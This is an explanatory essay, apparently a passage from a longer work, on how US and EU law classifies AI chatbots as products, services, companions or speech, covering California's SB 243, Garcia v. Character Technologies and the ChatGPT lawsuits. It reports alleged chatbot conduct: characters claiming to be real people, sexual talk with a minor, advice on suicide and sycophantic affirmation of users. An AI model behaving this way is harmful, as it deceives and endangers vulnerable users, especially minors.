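# Tool, product, service, companion or agent: how the legal category of an AI system decides its safety duties

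## What a legal category does, and the categories in dispute

A chatbot is a program that simulates human conversation by replying to what a user types or says. Chatbots have existed for about sixty years. Current ones run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large collections of text, and can discuss almost anything and adapt to the user. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, distinguishes two kinds. Companies design companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for a continuing personal relationship with the user. They sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many purposes, though some people also use these for company.

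The legal category of AI systems is unsettled. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that their makers generally describe them as services, platforms or tools. The bill would classify them as consumer products, and injured users have already sued over chatbots as defective products. Some legislatures have created a separate category for companions, and others have regulated chatbots that offer therapy under professional licensing laws. Each category brings its own safety duties, enforcers and remedies. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counted around 100 chatbot bills in American legislatures this year, of which 16 became law.

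Suppose a 16-year-old starts using a general assistant for homework. It has a voice and remembers earlier conversations. Some months later she talks to it every night about things she tells nobody else, and she has connected it to a shopping account so it can buy things for her. Her use has changed, but the company has sold the same system under the same description throughout. This is plausible, since the Congressional Research Service notes that general assistants can recall earlier questions and tailor their answers, and that many do not explicitly avoid conversations that become emotional or intimate. The student's assistant could fall into several legal categories at once, because most of the labels come from different bodies of law and do not exclude one another.

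### From definition to remedy

A legislature or court defines a legal category, and that definition determines which systems and companies the rules cover. A covered company then owes certain duties, and the law that creates those duties usually also sets who can enforce them and what a victim can recover.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, contains every link of this chain in one short statute. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts some systems, including bots that a business uses only for customer service. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. The operator must maintain a protocol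 for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

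Each link can decide the outcome for the student. If her assistant falls outside the definition, the operator owes her none of these duties. If the assistant falls inside it but the operator does not know that she is 16, the operator must still maintain the crisis protocol but need not give her break reminders. If she sues, the amount she can recover depends on the number of violations, and the statute does not explain how to count them. An operator that omitted the reminder on thirty long evenings may have committed one violation, with a minimum of $1,000, or thirty, with a minimum of $30,000.

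Enforcement can differ even where the duties look alike. Under New York's companion law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, the state's attorney general investigates violations and goes to court, as Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* explains. The attorney general can act before anyone is harmed, but an injured family cannot make the attorney general take up its case. A private right of action, like California's, lets the family sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of 98 bills in 34 states, found that most of the 2026 proposals, like New York's law, give enforcement to attorneys general. Most also set civil penalties, which are fines that normally go to the state rather than the victim. Some add a right for individuals to sue.

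### Categories before harm and after it

Some categories let a company know its duties before it sells anything, while others matter only when someone has been harmed and a court has to decide who pays. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the first kind of law as public safety standards that a central authority sets and enforces, and the second as a decentralised system in which injured people sue. "Medical device", the European Union's "high-risk AI system" and "companion chatbot" belong to the first kind, although California also lets users of companion chatbots sue after they are harmed. American courts mostly apply the categories "product", "service" and "speech" after harm has occurred.

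Control before sale is at its strictest for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines data on the risks and benefits of high-risk devices, and makers must meet its safety requirements before selling them. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, relies partly on self-classification. Under *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an outside assessment of its health and safety risks under EU product law. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in an annex to the Act, unless it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider (the body that develops a system or markets it under its own name) that considers its listed system harmless must write down its reasons before marketing it and show them to national authorities on request. These rules apply from December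 2, 2027 for listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for products and their components.

The two kinds of category differ in whose view of the system counts first. Much of the European classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the AI Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under that test, the student's assistant is first classified by what the company advertised. A court that hears her case two years later will have evidence of how she used it at night. California's definition is somewhere between the two because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended.

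Sharkey argues for using regulation and lawsuits together. Regulators facing a new technology seldom know enough to write good rules, and lawsuits reveal information about hazards, as they have with drugs the FDA had approved. This seems right, but lawsuits provide that information only after somebody has been hurt.

Unlike the other categories courts use, speech creates no safety duty. If a court treats a chatbot's output as protected speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far judges and legislatures can impose duties on it.

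### What an injured user has to prove

Suppose the student's health gets worse and her parents blame the conversations. Without a specific statute, they would rely on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes the two routes that matter here.

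The first is negligence, which is liability for carelessness. The parents would have to prove that the company owed their daughter a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, they would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough, which typically means that the company could have foreseen harm of this sort. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over money alone, so if the assistant's only fault were to spend $400 on things she never wanted, negligence law might be of little help to her.

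Under strict liability, a seller can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person generally has to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. Courts have justified holding careful sellers liable partly on the ground that a business is often better placed than a customer to bear the loss or insure against it. The claim requires a product, so a company can defeat it by persuading the court that it supplied a service.

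American law recognises three kinds of defect. The online textbook Open Casebook takes them from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a treatise that summarises the law and binds only courts that have adopted it. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as the hairline fracture that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode in Sharkey's example. A design defect is in the design itself, so every copy has it. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a risk that was not obvious.

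A claim over the student's assistant would almost certainly concern design or warnings, since she used the same software as everyone else and it worked as the company built it. For design claims, most courts now weigh the design's benefits against its risks. The *Restatement* is more demanding and requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. Her parents might propose an assistant that limits its memory of personal disclosures when the user is a minor, or one that ends long conversations at night. The company could reply that memory makes the assistant useful for a term's worth of homework. For warnings, the usual test is whether the maker acted reasonably. The duty to warn can continue after the sale if the seller learns, or should have learned, of a substantial risk. This could matter a lot for a system that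 a student first uses for homework and then, over several months, starts to confide in.

"Strict" liability is less strict than its name suggests in the cases that chatbots are likely to produce, because weighing risks against benefits brings back much of negligence's inquiry into reasonableness. The product label still helps the plaintiff, though it does not make compensation automatic. It moves attention from the developer's conduct, which outsiders can hardly see, to the product itself, and she does not have to argue separately that the company owed her a duty of care.

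Much of what courts have decided about chatbots so far comes from an early stage of litigation, when a defendant can file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before the parties have gathered and tested the evidence. The judge must decide whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim under some legal theory (Laizure, *When can you file a Rule 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss?*). In answering that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design. The court did not establish that the design was defective or that it caused any harm.

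### Tool, product, service, companion, agent

"Tool" is mostly a word that companies use for their systems, and it is seldom a legal category. It suggests that the user is responsible, as when someone misuses a hammer. But a hammer is also a product, and its maker may be liable if the head flies off. Calling a system a tool can still have indirect legal effects. In Europe it can help to establish the system's intended purpose, and in the United States it can support a claim to one of the exemptions in companion laws for customer service or productivity software.

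The *Restatement* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" (quoted in Bexis, 2023). Other things also count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software is hard to classify under this definition. Sanchez (2026) reads it as extending to intangible things, but the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, reports that a federal appeals court applied the definition and held that the software in dispute was not a product.

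A service is work that one person does for another, and the *Restatement* excludes services, even commercial ones, from its definition of a product. Courts drew the line to protect professionals such as doctors, accountants and architects, whose work depends on judgment and who are normally liable only for carelessness. An AI assistant exercises no human judgment of that kind. Sharkey compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to off-the-shelf goods, because everybody receives the same underlying system, and puts a model adapted to one law firm's work closer to a service. An assistant with months of memory about one user is harder to place than either.

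The term "companion" has legal force only where a statute provides it, and statutes define the term differently. The Future of Privacy Forum found definitions that depend on what a system can do, on how it behaves with users, and on what its maker designed or marketed it for. The student's assistant might well meet the first kind of definition but not the last.

"Agent" has two meanings. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, and the agent's acts bind that person. A related rule makes employers liable for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. In the AI industry, an agent is a system that carries out tasks such as purchases with little supervision, and the term doesn't imply any legal status. The assistant is an agent in the industry's sense when it orders something through the student's account, but whether the order legally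 binds her to pay is a separate question.

| Category | Typical duty | Typical enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | None of its own; the description may support an exemption | None |
| Product | Sell it without defects in manufacture, design or warnings | Injured people, through lawsuits |
| Service | Take reasonable care | Injured people, through lawsuits |
| Speech | None; constitutional protection may limit other duties | Courts, when a defendant raises it |
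| Companion chatbot | Disclose that it is an AI; maintain a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Attorney general in New York; injured users in California |
| High-risk AI system (EU) | Meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | National authorities |
| Medical device (US) | Meet safety requirements before sale | Food and Drug Administration |
| Legal agent | Act within the authority given; the person represented answers for those acts | The person represented and those the agent dealt with, through lawsuits |

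## Product or service: the chatbot cases in court

Strict liability does not cover services, so a company sued over a chatbot has good reason to argue that it provides a service. Older law gives judges little help with that argument. The 1965 edition of the *Restatement* made sellers strictly liable for defective products, a rule that Florida's supreme court has adopted, but it did not define "product." Its examples were objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The definition that courts now often consult dates from 1998.

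### Why courts treated software as a service

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) reviewed the older cases in an order on lawsuits over social media addiction. Courts have treated some intangible things as products, but not ideas. Most treat electricity as a product once it has passed through the customer's meter, and some have applied product liability to navigational charts with false information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts who had fallen severely ill after relying on a reference book sued its publisher. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the printed book could be a product but that the ideas in it could not. The court also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

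Whether software counted as a product or a service often depended on how the seller supplied it. In contract law, courts have treated some mass-marketed packages as goods, and software written for a single customer as a service. Online software resembles both, because everybody gets the same program but it runs largely on the company's computers. Several courts called it a service, in cases over an online game, a jail's health-records system, Facebook, Airbnb and Snapchat. The Northern District of California found that these courts gave little or no reasoning, presumably because the answer seemed obvious or nobody had contested it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a law firm's commentary, also describes courts as traditionally hesitant about software. But rulings with so little reasoning are weak authority when both sides argue the point.

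Of the older cases, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is the closest to chatbots. The mother of a murdered man sued the designer of a statistical model that New Jersey courts used when deciding whom to release before trial. A federal appeals court held that the model was not a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and because the court did not regard information, guidance and recommendations as products. A chatbot company sells its system to the public, so it cannot use the first reason, but the second applies rather well to a chatbot.

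### The social media order of November 2023

In the social media litigation, the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube argued that their platforms were communication services. The plaintiffs replied that the companies themselves called the platforms products and employed "product managers". The court rejected both positions as too simple and called a label alone "hollow". It also rejected an argument that the apps are tangible because they buzz and vibrate, since the phone vibrates, not the app. It found no useful likeness between a social media app and a storage container from a shop.

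The court instead examined each feature that the plaintiffs considered defective. It first excluded the features that other federal law protects, including recommendation algorithms. For each of the nine that remained, it asked whether the feature resembled something in a physical product, and whether the complaint concerned the platform's design or the ideas that people exchanged on it. All nine features passed this test.

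| Alleged defect | Why the court treated it as part of a product |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks, parental controls and parental notices | Medicine bottles and televisions have child locks |
| No limits on the length of sessions | Timers, alarms and phones' screen-time alerts do the same job |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | The user operates the process without help from an employee |
| Appearance-altering filters, and no labels on edited images | The complaint concerns the editing tool and not the picture |
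| No way to report child abuse material without an account | This is a matter of interface and system design |

This approach suits software better than a single ruling on a whole platform, since one app can contain a timer, a shop and a library. But a company may not know which of its features count as products until a judge has ruled on each one.

The ruling also depended on where the plaintiffs lived. The court dismissed the strict product liability claims from five states. Both sides agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise such claims, and Ohio limits its product law to tangible things. If the student with the homework assistant lives in Ohio, her parents may lose their strict liability claim before the court considers how the chatbot works.

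The court's finding that the case involved products also helped the plaintiffs' negligence claims, because manufacturers owe users a duty to design reasonably safe products and to warn about risks. The court did not apply a higher standard for children, but it did expect the companies to take their users' age into account.

Later events suggest that plaintiffs can win claims about a platform's design without having to prove that the platform is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should treat platform features as products, reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The jury found negligence, so the verdict supports the blog's proposal only indirectly, but it shows that jurors will blame a company for how its app works.

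### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot came from Florida. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had developed language models at Google, including LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets users talk to "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. The Characters stutter, show the dots that indicate someone is typing, and often insist they are real people when asked. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

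Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to her complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, he became addicted within a couple of months. He mostly talked to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of these conversations became sexual. He also used a Character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without the Character he felt he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone. He found it days later, exchanged a few last messages with the Character, and died by suicide.

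Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case and that Character.AI was a service. On the First Amendment argument, the court said only that it was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

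The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed the second argument in a few pages of its order of May 21, 2025. Florida law does not define "product", so its judges look at the purpose of strict liability and at decisions elsewhere. The court relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial judge had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff in that case, who blamed the app for distracting drivers, so the claim did not concern any idea the app expressed.

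Garcia's complaint was more mixed, covering both content and design. She objected to what the Characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its Characters human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". It therefore treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. In *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, a summary for a law firm, Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) also stress this limit.

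The court's reasoning on cause is the weakest part of the ruling. Almost any harmful content reaches a person only because somebody designed a way to deliver it. The mushroom book in *Winter* reached the readers it harmed only because a publisher had printed and sold it, yet the judges refused to treat its contents as a product. A tighter test would be whether the injury would probably have happened if the app had produced similar messages without the particular defect. The lack of age checks might well pass this test, since a working check could have kept a 14-year-old off the app. A missing report button is a less convincing cause of what happened to him.

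**Google as a component maker.** Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially takes part in building it into the finished product and this makes the product defective and causes the harm. Google argued that it had done neither. The court agreed that a claim would fail if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that without Google's specialised chips the app "wouldn't be a product". The court let the claim continue. It also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, because Google's researchers had reported on the dangers of its models and its computing services catered to the company's particular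 needs.

This part of the ruling may matter a great deal to the AI industry because many chatbot companies build on another firm's model. A developer that helps a customer turn its model into a companion for teenagers is closer to Google's alleged role than one that offers every customer the same model on standard terms.

Garcia's negligence claim also survived. She had argued that the company owed her son a duty because it controlled the app, and the court found no authority for that. But Florida recognises a duty when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk that they can control, and the court held that releasing Character.AI to the public had created such a risk. The court did not use the word "product" in this reasoning, so the claim would probably have continued even if the judge had called the app a service.

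The court dismissed only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida typically requires offensive physical contact for this claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that criticises the ruling, explains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The National Law Review reports that the court also refused to certify an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026. The ruling does not bind other judges, though they may follow it if they find it persuasive.

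Lawyers disagree about how much the *Garcia* ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, groups it with the social media order as rejecting the idea that AI tools fall outside product law by definition. Goldman, a law professor, is more sceptical. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he warns that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end, though he also thinks the lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry. Because *Garcia* settled, we will not learn from it whether such claims ultimately succeed.

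### The ChatGPT cases

OpenAI now faces a much larger group of lawsuits. On February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve of them, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties, so that one judge can manage them all. The coordinated cases are titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). They concern GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. OpenAI supported coordination, while two of the plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it.

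The petition blames a set of design features for making users psychologically dependent:

- a lasting memory that accumulated intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms meant to convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels
- a push to prolong conversations over many turns
- availability at any hour, which could displace relationships with people

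Unlike the timers and parental controls in the social media order, sycophancy has no obvious physical counterpart. The plaintiffs also make simpler allegations, including that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and did not warn users about its risks.

The best-known of the twelve is *Raine v. OpenAI*. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him about suicide and offered to help write a note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI answered in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company made two claims that do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. It said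 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the coordinated litigation will rewrite AI product liability law. That may happen, because a single ruling on product status would probably settle the question for all twelve cases, at least until an appeal. But Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, points out that coordinating the cases does not decide their merits. Judge Murphy's order paused disputes over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a trial judge took charge. A court would usually first decide whether ChatGPT is a product when ruling on those disputes.

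A parallel federal case has not settled the question either. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI separately in state court. Courthouse News reports that both estates plead strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, alongside negligence. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state one, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, because the state case centres on the mother's death. Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the federal case, quotes him as saying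 that federal courts often decide product liability questions about new technology, which was a reason to keep the case in federal court. He did not rule that ChatGPT is a product, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have done so.

Plaintiffs' lawyers are preparing for courts to treat chatbots as either products or services. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, the plaintiff pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. He adds a claim for "negligent undertaking", which generally means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims will fail and the others can continue. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

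### The arguments for each label

The argument that a chatbot is a product starts from the *Restatement*'s test of similar distribution and use, since a chatbot company supplies one system to millions of people, much as a car maker does. The social media court did not accept this argument for whole platforms, partly because people can reach them on the web without downloading an app. That distinction seems weak, because the student's assistant affects her in the same way whether she opens it in an app or a browser.

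Supporters of the product label also say that no professional exercises judgment during the conversation. The social media court used similar reasoning when it distinguished a user who deletes her own account from a customer whose bank closes one for her. The company can reply that its staff keep updating, monitoring and restricting the system, which looks more like a continuing service than a sale. But this reply may hurt the company more than it helps. Unlike a car maker, which cannot fix the brakes of every car overnight, a chatbot company can often change its system for everyone at once, which is a reason to expect more of it.

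The purpose of strict liability can support extending it to chatbots, because the company creates the risk, earns the profit and is usually best placed to add safeguards. But a judge cannot use that purpose alone to decide where products end and services begin. A hospital is also better placed than its patients to prevent mistakes and insure against them, yet the law normally makes an injured patient prove carelessness.

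The simplest argument for calling a chatbot a service is that the user never acquires anything, because the model stays on the company's computers and any payment is for access. But since 1994, as the Middle District of Florida mentions in *Garcia*, Florida courts have held businesses strictly liable for defective products they lease out, even though the customer never owns them. Lack of ownership therefore does not settle whether a chatbot is a product, although it is harder to identify what a chatbot's user is renting than what someone who leases a machine is renting.

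A company can also argue that every conversation is made to order, and that courts treat custom software as a service. But in the custom software cases, people wrote or adapted the software for one customer, while a chatbot adapts itself automatically, by a process the company designed once for everybody. The company's argument is stronger if the chatbot has memory, because after six months the student's assistant may respond to her quite differently than to a classmate, though even then no employee decided on the difference.

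The most serious argument for the defence is that a chatbot supplies information and conversation, which courts do not treat as products. Google made this argument in May 2026, when it asked a federal court to dismiss a father's lawsuit over the suicide of his son, who had used Google's Gemini chatbot. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's position that the complaint mentions design but is really about what the chatbot said. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google also considers chatbots' "dynamic outputs" unsuited to product liability law.

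Google's argument shows why the social media order is difficult to apply to chatbots. A social network builds the platform and its users write most of the posts, so a court can examine the platform's design separately. A chatbot company's product writes the text itself, which makes design and text harder to separate. Age checks and session limits work the same way whatever the chatbot says, so they fit the 2023 order easily. Memory is less clear, because a company can switch it off without editing any particular sentence, but what the chatbot remembers affects what it writes next. A human-like manner and sycophancy appear mainly in the words themselves. The court in *Garcia* still counted human mannerisms as a design choice, going further than the social media court had to.

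That step has a reasonable defence. The error in the mushroom book was a statement about mushrooms, whereas a tendency to agree with users, whatever they believe, is a pattern of behaviour across millions of conversations. The company can measure that pattern and try to change it through training. A complaint about it resembles a complaint about a car that pulls to the left, while a complaint about a single bad answer is much closer to *Winter*. Plaintiffs should therefore do better when they can show the pattern, which will usually require the company's own test results.

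Some writers think plaintiffs should not rely at all on chatbots being classed as products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* doubts that strict liability applies to language models, because courts usually treat software as a service, and turns to negligence as the alternative. It is a little too pessimistic about strict liability after *Garcia*, but pleading negligence is sound advice, and the complaints against OpenAI already include both claims.

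### Naming a safer design

If a plaintiff persuades a court that a chatbot is a product, the court must still decide whether its design was defective. The 1998 *Restatement* requires her to name a reasonable alternative design. The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where the ChatGPT cases are coordinated. The state's supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In practice, she will still want to show the jury an alternative, because it is hard to call a risk excessive without some idea of how to avoid it.

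This is not especially difficult for the features around a language model, such as memory or session length, because an engineer can describe each change and estimate its cost. The company will object that some users would lose something they value, and juries can weigh that objection. For example, a night-shift worker may not want a midnight limit, and an adult with nobody else to talk to may want the memory.

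The model's own behaviour is a different problem because developers do not write a rule that makes a chatbot sycophantic, so an expert cannot propose deleting one. Sycophancy emerges from training on very large amounts of text and on human ratings of the model's answers. Developers can retrain the model to agree less, but this may also make it colder towards people in distress or more argumentative about harmless matters. A plaintiff who proposes "the same model without the sycophancy" has described only a result, and the company can fairly ask how anyone would have achieved it at the time.

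She could get around this if another company's model, or an earlier version of the same one, behaved better under the same tests. The petition against OpenAI describes "heightened" sycophancy, and that word could matter because if a previous version flattered users less, the company had already built an alternative. OpenAI could still answer that the older version was worse in other respects.

Proving that the alternative would have prevented the injury is even harder. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. Suppose that experts replay the student's conversations 1,000 times on each version, and that the original encourages her to hide her illness from her parents in 300 runs and the alternative in 100. This is good evidence that the alternative is safer, but it does not establish what the alternative would have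 said to her on a particular night in March, or what she would then have done. Courts face a similar problem in toxic exposure cases, where they must use statistics about groups to decide what harmed one person. Some accept evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. It is unclear whether they would accept such reasoning about a conversation.

### The student's case under each label

Suppose the student develops serious depression, and her parents blame the months of nightly conversations. Before release, the company had consulted child psychologists and tested the memory feature for six months without finding a problem.

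**Under strict liability**, the parents would first name features: the memory, the warm human-sounding voice, the absence of an age check and the lack of any limit on late sessions. A judge who followed the 2023 order would readily accept the age check and the limit as parts of a product. Acceptance of the voice and its warmth would depend more on whether the judge found *Garcia* persuasive. The parents would then have to prove that one of these features was defective and caused her illness. They would not have to show that anyone at the company was careless, so the six months of testing would not be a complete defence. The tests might still help the company, because a jury comparing risks and benefits would hear that experts had looked for the danger and not found it. They would help even more against the claim that the company should have warned her, which usually depends on whether the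 company acted reasonably.

**Under negligence**, the parents would first have to show that the company owed the student a duty. In Florida they could argue, as Garcia did, that it had released a system with a foreseeable risk that it could control. Companies strongly dispute this point. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The student has a stronger case than the victims of a shooting, because she was the user and the assistant had stored months of her disclosures. The outcome would then depend on the company's conduct, and the company might win because of the six months of testing. But if the parents found an internal report showing that the company knew teenagers were talking to the assistant until three in the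 morning, they would have a strong claim even if the judge had called the assistant a service.

The parents would have to prove causation under both theories, which may well be their hardest task. The company would search her history for earlier signs of depression and count every time the assistant had told her to talk to a doctor. OpenAI did both in its answer in *Raine*. The company could also raise the same free-speech defence against either claim.

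Whether the assistant is classed as a product or a service could change who pays damages. If the company had licensed its model from another developer, the parents could sue that developer under strict liability as a component maker, provided that the model itself was defective or the developer had helped build it into the assistant. In a negligence claim, they would have to show that the developer itself had been careless towards people like their daughter.

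Classifying the assistant as a product would not help her recover the $400 it spent, because strict product liability, like negligence, mainly covers injuries to people and damage to their property. She would have to rely on other law, such as contract law and the rules on who is liable for an agent's purchases.

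## Product or speech: the First Amendment and Section 230

The First Amendment protects speech from the government. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied it to private lawsuits too, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. A chatbot company can therefore lose the argument over whether its chatbot is a product or a service and still win its case. Character Technologies made the First Amendment its first defence in *Garcia*. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the company compared the lawsuit to failed ones over music, films, television and video games, and argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech even when a suicide results.

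A company can base this defence on its own right to speak, which treats the chatbot's output as the company's expression, or on its users' right to receive the output, whoever or whatever produced it. Barthold (2026) supports both arguments in *AI + 1A*. For the company's right, Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as editorial judgment. Barthold argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails.

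Character Technologies relied on its users' First Amendment right. Goldman sees the appeal of this approach, because a company that never claims to publish the output can still deny being its publisher if somebody sues for defamation. But he also thinks the company gave up some of its best arguments by taking it.

### What the Garcia court held about speech

The court held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. It also said it was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. Because this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, the defendants could have raised the defence again later, but the parties settled first.

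Many reports went further than the judge did. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* reported that she had ruled that free speech protections "cannot apply" to a chatbot. The law firm Akin titled its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). That title is accurate in one narrow sense, because the judge wrote in a footnote to the order that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. Goldman points out that nobody had claimed otherwise. Newspapers and their readers have free speech rights even though a printing press has none.

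The defendants had compared Characters to video game characters and to people on social media (Verfassungsblog, 2025), and the First Amendment protects interactions with both. The judge questioned how a chatbot resembles either. Mondaq explains that people speak to players through the characters in a video game, and the judge was not convinced that a chatbot communicates in a similar way.

She also drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) summarises Barrett's example of a platform that uses an algorithm to remove hateful posts but lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Barrett suggested that such an algorithm might not express anything on the platform's behalf. Goldman correctly objects that Barrett's opinion is not the law, but a trial judge facing such a new question had few better authorities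 to use.

### Three premises and their objections

The argument for protection is that words convey ideas, so a chatbot's words are speech. Goldman considers this beyond serious dispute. But TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief to the court that a language model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose, because the model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data. Garcia's lawyers cited a case in which the owners of Blackie, a talking cat, argued that a city was violating his right to speak. The judges doubted that he had such a right, according to the National Constitution Center. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced.

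Courts sometimes ask whether someone intended to convey a particular message and whether an audience would probably understand it. They developed this test for conduct, such as displaying a flag. The Supreme Court has since warned against requiring a clear message, because that would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse unprotected. But Pollock and Carroll at least meant to make something, so these examples don't help much with the objection about intent.

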